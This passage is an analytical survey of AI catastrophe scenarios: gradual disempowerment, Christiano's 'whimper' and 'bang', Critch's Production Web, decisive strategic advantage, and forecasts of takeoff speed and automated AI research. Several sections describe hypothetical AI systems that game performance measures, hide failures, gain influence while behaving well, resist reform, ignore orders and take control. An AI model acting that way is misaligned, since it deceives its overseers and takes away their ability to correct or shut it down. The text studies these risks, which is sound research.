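A government's budget shows the change most clearly. Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. Even leaders who care nothing for the public have a reason to fund schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers earn more and so pay more tax. They also have a reason to fear a general strike, which would cost the state $40 billion, or 40% of its income, if half the workforce stopped working for a year.

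AI companies then take over most of the work. The state's income doubles to 200 billion dollars, with 190 billion from taxes on AI profits and 10 billion from taxes on people's work. A strike by half the remaining workers would now cost the state 5 billion dollars, or 2.5% of its income. The government can afford to send every household a generous payment, so people may live better than before, but they now depend on the government much more than it depends on them. If it stops the payments to a town that protests, the town loses most of its income while the government loses almost no revenue.

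Kulveit and colleagues base their case on rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. When a state doesn't need taxes, its citizens participate less in politics, and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one, though it also still taxes its workers. This suggests that strong democratic institutions can survive a windfall, at least if they exist before the money arrives.

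In another way, the comparison with oil may understate the danger. Oil states still need human soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this check in their work on coups. A state that automated those jobs as well would remove it, even if nobody was planning a coup.

Voters could still remove the government, so losing the leverage they have as taxpayers wouldn't by itself end democracy. Pensioners in many countries keep their incomes without working, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old themselves. In a state funded by AI profits, people would have to depend much more on their votes.

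### Why institutions may not correct one another

If companies stop serving people, the government might step in. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on this, because institutions can also make each other worse. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem in one part of society may also worsen problems in another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would reduce poverty, but it would also make people dependent on the state. If the government then protected them from manipulative AI media, it would gain power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would also let the media influence the government more by persuading voters. Companies, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to use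 more AI, so no institution is sure to keep working well enough to correct the others.

These are reasons to think correction could fail, but they don't show that it will. In many countries, governments eventually taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising despite the tobacco industry's opposition. That took decades, and millions of smokers died in the meantime. The tobacco companies also never ran the ministries that regulated them, as AI systems might.

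### Getting what you measure

Christiano's "whimper" scenario gives another reason why AI might lead society to an outcome nobody wants. In *What failure looks like*, he contrasts goals that people can measure over a short time with goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but can't learn by trial and error whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society's ability to reach measurable goals improves much faster than its ability to reach the others.

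Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first it may do this by catching more criminals. Later, it may be easier to hide failures and suppress complaints. Companies might likewise go from serving customers to manipulating them. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complex, people need AI to find the faults, and they have to judge that AI by some measure too. Eventually, large numbers of AI systems work against reform because it would lower their scores.

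Christiano thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people might be unable to reverse the change later because AI systems would by then be doing almost everything and wouldn't want people to take back control. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important fields.

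In Christiano's account, all this happens because developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend. A police AI that hides crimes, for example, isn't doing what the public wanted. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose influence even if each AI system followed its instructions. A company or government could have perfectly obedient AI and still have less reason to care about everyone else. Better alignment would therefore do a lot to solve Christiano's problem but leave much of the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

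### The Production Web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition between companies could lead to human extinction. In his story, several firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated businesses in materials, construction and robotics begin to trade with one another, until together they can run without outside inputs. Critch calls this network the Production Web.

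Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law is based mainly on whether consumers benefit. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies, whose facilities are too well defended to shut down. Production then uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air until nobody can survive.

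Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand more detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Both versions end the same way as the original. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, and anyone can walk at the front. If the Production Web works like this, correcting or shutting down one company wouldn't stop it.

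The ending is the weakest part of the story. The companies' shareholders need air, so an AI manager that did what its owners wanted would protect the air supply, and would try to reach an agreement with rivals if one company couldn't do it alone. This doesn't happen in the story because the companies' real objectives are an opaque product of training for productivity, which means the AI systems are already misaligned. Defenders could reply that the misalignment might start small and grow as boards gave up regular checks to keep pace with competitors. That would explain how the owners lose control, but not why the systems would come to place no value on human life.

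### Where competition matters

Propagandists, criminals and an anxious government could do most of the damage in Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario without a race, though a race would lead people to deploy AI faster and with less care. The police force in Christiano's "whimper" can also fail without a rival, because its performance measures stop working once AI finds easier ways to score well on them. Competition matters in his account mainly when a country tries to slow down and falls behind economically and militarily, but it drives the Production Web scenario from beginning to end.

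Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a major reason people would hand over control to AI, but not the only one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trades better than its rivals' human staff, which encourages the rivals to adopt AI too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets. But people may also hand over control without competitive pressure. Rulers may prefer AI officials because they won't challenge authority, and lonely people may prefer AI companions because they never lose patience. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more likely to use AI.

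Competition probably threatens people's control more than their survival. A rich economy can feed people cheaply, but waiting for them to make decisions might slow its growth a lot. Suppose two countries with equally large economies could each grow by 20% a year. If supporting its people reduces one country's growth to 19.8%, the other's economy will be only about 9% larger after fifty years. If the first country also requires humans to approve every important decision, and this reduces its growth to 15%, the other's economy will be more than eight times as large.

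The growth rates are invented, but they show why competition is a better argument for relative than for absolute disempowerment. People in a rich, automated country would starve only if whoever controlled it refused to spend a little to feed them. They would be in more danger from abroad, since a rival with eight times the resources might take their land.

### Assistance and replacement

People lose implicit control only when AI replaces them. An AI that helps a nurse treat twice as many patients makes the nurse more valuable, and a nurses' strike would do more harm. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI can do only some of the work, then collapse before it can do all of it. If the model is right, rising wages wouldn't show that people were safe from losing control.

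As long as some essential tasks need people, the people who do those tasks keep their leverage, but there may not be many of them. If a country needed only ten thousand technicians to keep its machines running, those technicians could bring the country to a halt, while everyone else would have little to bargain with.

Most of the damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario requires only that AI help people do harmful things. The mass unemployment does require AI to replace people, but the blackouts and riots don't. Measures of success can mislead police officers who still make every arrest themselves. The officers can choose better measures as long as they understand what is going on, so the "whimper" becomes permanent only when AI replaces human judgement. The Production Web requires AI to replace people in almost all work, including physical work, because a company that depends on human miners can't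 let them die.

Accumulated harm could contribute to a collapse well before AI can do everything people do, but permanently disempowering people would require AI that can do nearly all the work institutions depend on. Systems that capable might also be able to seize power, so the gradual loss of human influence could become most dangerous at about the same time as a sudden takeover becomes possible.

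## Views that join the two routes or reject the contrast

If a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of influence could become possible at about the same time, one may lead to the other. Several researchers describe catastrophes that combine the two routes. Others think the contrast leaves something out, or doubt that either route is likely to end in existential catastrophe.

### Takeover from inside an automated society

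In Christiano's "bang" scenario, many ordinary deployments put misaligned systems in positions from which they can later take control. During training, developers try out huge numbers of ways for a model to behave and keep those that score well. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that a system seeking influence would also score well, because good work is a good way to gain influence. He thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default. But he had some doubt, because training changes a model in small steps, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

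Testing may not remove these systems, for the same reason that Bostrom's treacherous turn would be hard to catch. People can spot such a system only while they understand it better than it understands their tests. As AI improves, people will need other AI systems to check for them, and those may have the same fault.

In Christiano's scenario, the systems make money for their owners and give sensible advice for years. Occasionally one fails badly, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Christiano points out that if people stop every small failure early, there may never be a medium-sized one that persuades governments to pay for a real solution.

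An AI system may behave well while people can still replace it. Once society can no longer recover from a correlated failure, the same system may gain more by securing its own position after a collapse. The next serious shock could then trigger that collapse. People repair the damage after an ordinary accident, but here the systems that caused it would still be running, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. People might also lose control without a visible disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

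This scenario belongs to the diffuse route because no single deployment is enough to cause the catastrophe, but it ends in a takeover. Each system also has less to do than the model in the laboratory story. That model has to escape, earn money and recruit helpers, whereas these systems already run companies and police forces. They may not need to agree on a plan in advance, since one shock could give all of them the same opportunity. But misalignment has to be common, and people have to miss or tolerate it in many products for years.

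Christiano made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which the same problems would arise inside one laboratory. His latest forecast is close to that exception. According to Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That would leave a society little time to automate its police and army first. He also thinks people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if development continues at full speed.

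### A slow takeoff with one winner

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He reasoned that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of the others could have taken over the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, so a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

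Technology companies often have leads of that length. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial inventions secret, but a company would have far fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Kokotajlo put the chance of one project getting far enough ahead at at least 30%.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his argument because he had confused a lead measured in years with a lead measured in ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find 100 useful ideas a year and the leading company has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, a rival can find those 300 ideas in less than four months. Kokotajlo's argument still requires a three-year lead, which would now take 3,000 secret ideas.

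A company that made all its own discoveries could keep a three-year lead, because its research would speed up too. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the company gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, which its rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

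The correction weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, already controlled by its own AI, taking over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't rule out the decisive route, but it makes the outcome depend much more on whether research is concentrated in one place.

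### Damage that makes an attack easier

The decisive route requires a system that no defender can match. A system could reach that point because it improves or because the defenders become weaker. Testing, isolation and vaccines might contain an engineered disease in a society that trusts its health officials. The same disease could spread much further after years of convincing fakes have led people to ignore official advice.

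This could make a catastrophe happen sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI attacker's strength starts at 20 points and grows by 10 a year, and that it needs 100 points to defeat society's defences. It would reach 100 in eight years. If accumulated damage also lowers that threshold by 5 points a year, the attacker succeeds in a little over five years. Whether a deployment is decisive can therefore depend on how much earlier damage has weakened a society's defences.

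But wider use of AI can also strengthen defences, for example by helping software companies find flaws before attackers do. Some kinds of damage would also hurt an AI attacker, which needs electricity and working computers. Gradual deployment makes a decisive attack easier only if it weakens defenders more than it helps them.

### How small chances of disaster add up

The risk of a catastrophe from a single decisive deployment can also build up over successive releases. If companies release twenty frontier models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, each model's chance would have to be about 0.05%.

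The total risk would be lower if the models shared one source of danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual training method is flawed. If it is flawed, each model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none does. The first model still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of twenty models causes a catastrophe is about 9%. Each safe release would also be some evidence that the method was sound. But in practice later models are more capable, so the danger may rise. The record of weaker models may also be little evidence about the first one able to take over.

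Even rules meant to encourage caution can miss this kind of risk. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that decision-makers should reject policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that the principle doesn't settle whether to judge each model separately or the whole series together. If regulators consider one model at a time, a tiny risk and a large benefit may justify each release. If they consider all the releases together, they will probably want to stop at some point, but it is hard to decide where, because the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk is vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have handled climate change.

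### Survival stories and slow damage

Vredenburgh also uses the contrast between the routes to criticise *AI Survival Stories*. One of that paper's four ways to survive is a technical plateau, in which the science stalls before AI becomes extremely powerful. Vredenburgh objects that a plateau would not stop damage from less powerful systems spread through politics, the economy and the armed forces, because people could go on deploying them.

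The objection raises the calculated risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a technical plateau, and each of the other three safeguards independently has a 50% chance of failing. If a plateau guarantees survival, the risk of catastrophe is 70% × 0.5³, or about 9%. If a plateau still leaves a 10% chance of an accumulated catastrophe, the risk rises by three percentage points to about 12%.

Another of the paper's survival stories is a worldwide ban on dangerous research, perhaps after a serious accident. Vredenburgh finds this more convincing for decisive risk than for accumulated damage. With accumulated damage, as with banks before a financial crisis, there may be no useful warning until society has passed its tipping point. She also sees a moral problem with waiting for an accident, because a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of one would be using the victims as a means to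 get a ban. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change people's minds but not bad enough to end civilisation.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could reply that if moderate systems can together threaten humanity's survival, AI is already extremely powerful and no technical plateau has occurred. Their original paper uses "extremely powerful" to mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. It deliberately leaves open how AI would destroy humanity, and lists gradual economic disempowerment as one possibility. This reply would preserve the model's logic, but a plateau would be much harder to achieve because progress would have to stop earlier.

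Their definition also excludes some outcomes on the diffuse route. They count it as a failure to survive if people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems hold political control and leave people plenty of freedom in their private lives. Kulveit and colleagues would consider the second outcome an enormous loss too.

### Must there be a decisive moment?

Someone could also reject the contrast by arguing that every irreversible outcome has a decisive moment. If people can reverse a change at the beginning but not at the end, there must be a last moment when they could have reversed it. Ord's phrase "the point where we failed" suggests such a moment. On this view, the diffuse route is only a slow approach to it.

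But there may be no exact moment when recovery becomes unlikely, because the chance of it could fall from 90% to 1% over thirty years without a noticeable drop in any month. People's dependence on AI and the systems' resistance to giving up control, the obstacles to reversal that Christiano described on AXRP, could both grow a little with each new task people hand over.

Even if there were an exact last moment, the deployment made then need not be decisive in the sense used here. It might be a payroll program that would have been harmless without the thousands of systems already in place. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo wrote that he had come to think less about decisive strategic advantage and more about "points of no return". A point of no return is the time when people lose the ability to change the outcome, whatever caused the loss. A slow catastrophe can have one even if no single deployment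 was enough to cause the catastrophe.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that either route is likely to end in an existential catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two computer scientists predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to use them. Invention can be fast, but organisations have to change how they work. After Edison's first central power station opened, electricity took nearly forty years to produce clear productivity gains, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

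Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

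*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled less important ones. A system that took its orders too literally, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, would fail at those early decisions. A system that hid its goals might handle them well, but they consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and defenders can protect whatever the model might attack.

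They take gradual harm more seriously. They write that their focus on inequality, surveillance and the loss of trust roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. But much of the damage in her account comes from attackers, while they worry about the current path of capitalism. They think the resulting harms could be extremely serious but are unlikely to be existential.

The evidence on adoption is a good reason to doubt that banks and ministries will hand over most of their work to AI within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about internal deployment, because a laboratory can put its newest model to work on AI research immediately. OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during tests, without any customer having to adopt them.

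The authors have since stated this limit more clearly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly while the speed of human and organisational change limits its effects. They report rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, but in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

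The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, because people who expect a decisive catastrophe usually expect the same break for which Narayanan makes an exception. The tests are evidence that this break had not fully happened, but AI could speed up research a great deal by doing only the parts with checkable answers. A takeover also would not require most people to lose their jobs first.

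Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace the idea of a sudden superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and call its continued influence a scandal. This origin may help explain the idea's popularity, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

### How researchers divide the probability

A survey from August 2020 found little agreement about which AI catastrophe scenario was most likely. The organisers asked 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Seventy-five of them replied.

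In one of the survey's scenarios, a single hostile system quickly became capable of dominating the world. Two others came from Christiano's "bang" and "whimper", and the remaining two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Most were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario.

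These figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million could have given the same answers as someone who thought it was one in two. They also don't divide neatly between the two routes, since war and misuse could belong to either. The "whimper" option excluded cases in which the single-system takeover or the "bang" also occurred, so if gradual damage made a takeover possible, respondents had to count the result as a takeover. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk and answered before modern chatbots existed, so the survey is mainly of historical interest.

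Recent forecasts by individuals are more about timing. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, harm from broad deployment may have only about two years to build up before much more capable systems arrive. On Erdil's median forecast, people would have more than a decade before AI could do all their work.

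## How takeoff speed bears on each route

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about when AI will match human experts. How quickly AI improves after that is a separate question, although people often argue for an early arrival and a fast takeoff together. AI could reach human level in 2027 and improve only gradually from there, or it could take another thirty years to reach human level and then far surpass people in a month.

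A takeoff is fast if AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months, and slow if that takes years or decades. People who expect a slow takeoff may still expect upheaval. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares forecasts by how fast the world economy would grow. At 3% growth a year, the economy doubles about every 23 years. Christiano expects it to double in about a year at some point before growth becomes faster still. Yudkowsky expects no such intermediate stage, so in his view the economy might look fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

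A fast takeoff makes the decisive route more likely, and a slow one makes the diffuse route more likely. In a fast takeoff, the first system able to overpower everyone would probably appear inside the company that built it, while most banks, ministries and armies were still using much weaker models. Rivals would have little time to copy it, and engineers would have had few chances to learn from similar systems. In a slow takeoff, many organisations would be using AI almost as good as the best by the time any system could overpower everyone. They could use it for defence and learn from smaller accidents, but they would also have had years to become dependent on it.

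But takeoff speed doesn't determine the route. In 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin sorted published stories of AI takeover by speed and by the number of systems that end up in control, and found a story for every combination.

| | One system or project wins | Many systems share control |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | A model inside one laboratory improves itself and takes over within weeks | Critch's "flash economy": several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the economy among themselves |
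| **Slow takeoff** | Kokotajlo's slow takeoff, in which the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Christiano's "whimper" and Critch's Production Web |

The flash economy would unfold in only months, but it fits the diffuse route better because each system has rivals of similar strength and none could take over alone. It would leave people almost no time to notice and correct mistakes, though they might expect more time when harm builds up across many systems.

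*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains why the number of systems can vary independently of takeoff speed. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, could speed up every project equally and leave none ahead. A sudden jump in progress is more likely to leave one project alone in the lead, because some project has to make the jump first. If the last missing idea is worth as much as all the earlier ones together, its discoverer pulls ahead even after decades of slow progress. High fixed costs also favour a few winners, since most competitors can't afford them. But a leader's advantages soon spread if developers can easily trade code and improvements.

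### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

The usual argument for a fast takeoff starts with AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that get more out of the same computers. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's present computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

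Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much AI researchers would speed up software progress. The model starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up by much less, because the AI researchers need computers to test their ideas and the number of computers stays the same. The median estimate is that software would improve eight times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range from two to thirty-two.

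At that pace, a short lead matters far more than it does now. If a rival automates its research three months after the leader, the leader makes 24 months of software progress in the meantime, measured at the old pace. Forethought assumes that software produces half of all AI progress and more computing power produces the rest, so this lead equals about 12 months of overall progress at the old pace, before counting any new computers.

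A lead of one year's overall progress would be a serious advantage over another company, but it's far from clear that it would let a company defeat a state. Forethought points out that it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. A year of progress is a third of either step. The calculation also depends on the rival being unable to use the leader's discoveries, an assumption that also weakened Kokotajlo's original argument.

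The eightfold speed-up is only the starting pace. Whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on the returns to research, r, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Better AI does more research, but improvements get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first.

In the simplest version of the model, twice as much AI labour gets twice as much research done, and AI labour doubles each time software doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software needs twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

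Forethought's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies the simple formula to those values. The last column starts from the eightfold speed-up and Forethought's assumption that software doubled every three months before that speed-up.

| r | Research needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Software progress during a three-month lead, at the old pace |
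|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | about 8 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | about 53 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | no limit in the simple formula |

The last row shows that the simple formula can't hold for long. Even at r = 1.2, the doublings take about 11 days, then 10, then 9, and so on. If this continued forever, software would become infinitely efficient in about 105 days. Forethought avoids this by capping efficiency at between a million and ten thousand trillion times its starting level, and by lowering r as software approaches the cap. The full model also accounts for researchers getting in one another's way and for the shortage of computers, which makes the changes more gradual.

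After these adjustments, Forethought gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. It also gives about a 40% chance that r is below 1, in which case the company would still get its initial boost but progress would then slow.

The main criticism of these results is that many of the inputs are guesses, and Forethought acknowledges that its results are "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement". One source for the initial speed-up is a survey of only five researchers, whose estimates of the effect on overall progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold. The ceiling is more uncertain still. The scenario also leaves out any pause to check that the new systems are safe or to understand them, so it describes what a company could do if it chose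 to go as fast as possible.

More recent estimates of r are somewhat higher. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Ho and Whitfill that found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But these values come from a period when people did most of the research, and they may not hold when AI does all of it.

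### Is AI research already speeding up?

The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff studied research at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They looked at internal results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

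The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

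METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. The finding is more credible than a company's claim about itself, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, but it covers only one company and readers have to take it partly on trust.

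A doubling of overall progress would mean AI had made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better ideas and more computing power. If only the ideas speed up, they must come perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding ideas takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, labour must be multiplied by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the present figure at around ten.

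Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost, close to Cotra's figure. This somewhat supports her reasoning, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and her result depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

Even a tenfold boost to labour needn't start an intelligence explosion, because a one-time gain makes work faster without making it keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computers. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reported gains, they estimated the recent figure at about 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to 2.4 times the original productivity and 15% to 4 times.

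By that estimate, the feedback was too weak to sustain itself, though the economists thought it was getting stronger. They describe the calculation as rough, and they published it in September, before METR's report. METR's findings are a reason to raise the 9% figure, but nobody has shown publicly that it has passed 15%.

### Could a shortage of computers slow it down?

Takeoff speed depends heavily on whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. If computing power for experiments limits AI research, adding millions of AI researchers would achieve little without more computers. If clever researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, or choose better ones, the extra labour would speed up progress much more.

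*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested both possibilities on company data and got opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, labour could readily replace computing power. In the second, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, labour could hardly replace it at all. Forethought's model falls between the two because it assumes that more labour always helps, but by less and less. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments already allow some predictions about large AI models, but nobody knows how far such predictions can go.

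Tom Davidson of Forethought, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks METR's result rules out the most pessimistic view, that computing power is already a strict limit. If it were, he argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a surge in AI labour without a similar surge in computing power wouldn't have doubled the pace. He still thinks computing power could become the limit later. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

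Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He says automation would probably make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't think society could handle that pace.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI has caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a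 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Its largest source of evidence was a single report, and if METR's estimate turned out to be 1.3 instead of 2, much of the change in the forecast would lose its support. But several of the group's simpler methods, which extrapolate recent trends without assuming further acceleration, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

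### Tasks that are easy to mark and tasks that aren't

METR's second set of results, published on 20 November, covers public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Another year at that rate would take them to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

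A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend look less impressive and, if anything, the recent part look more impressive, because models have kept up the pace on tasks where extra length adds difficulty.

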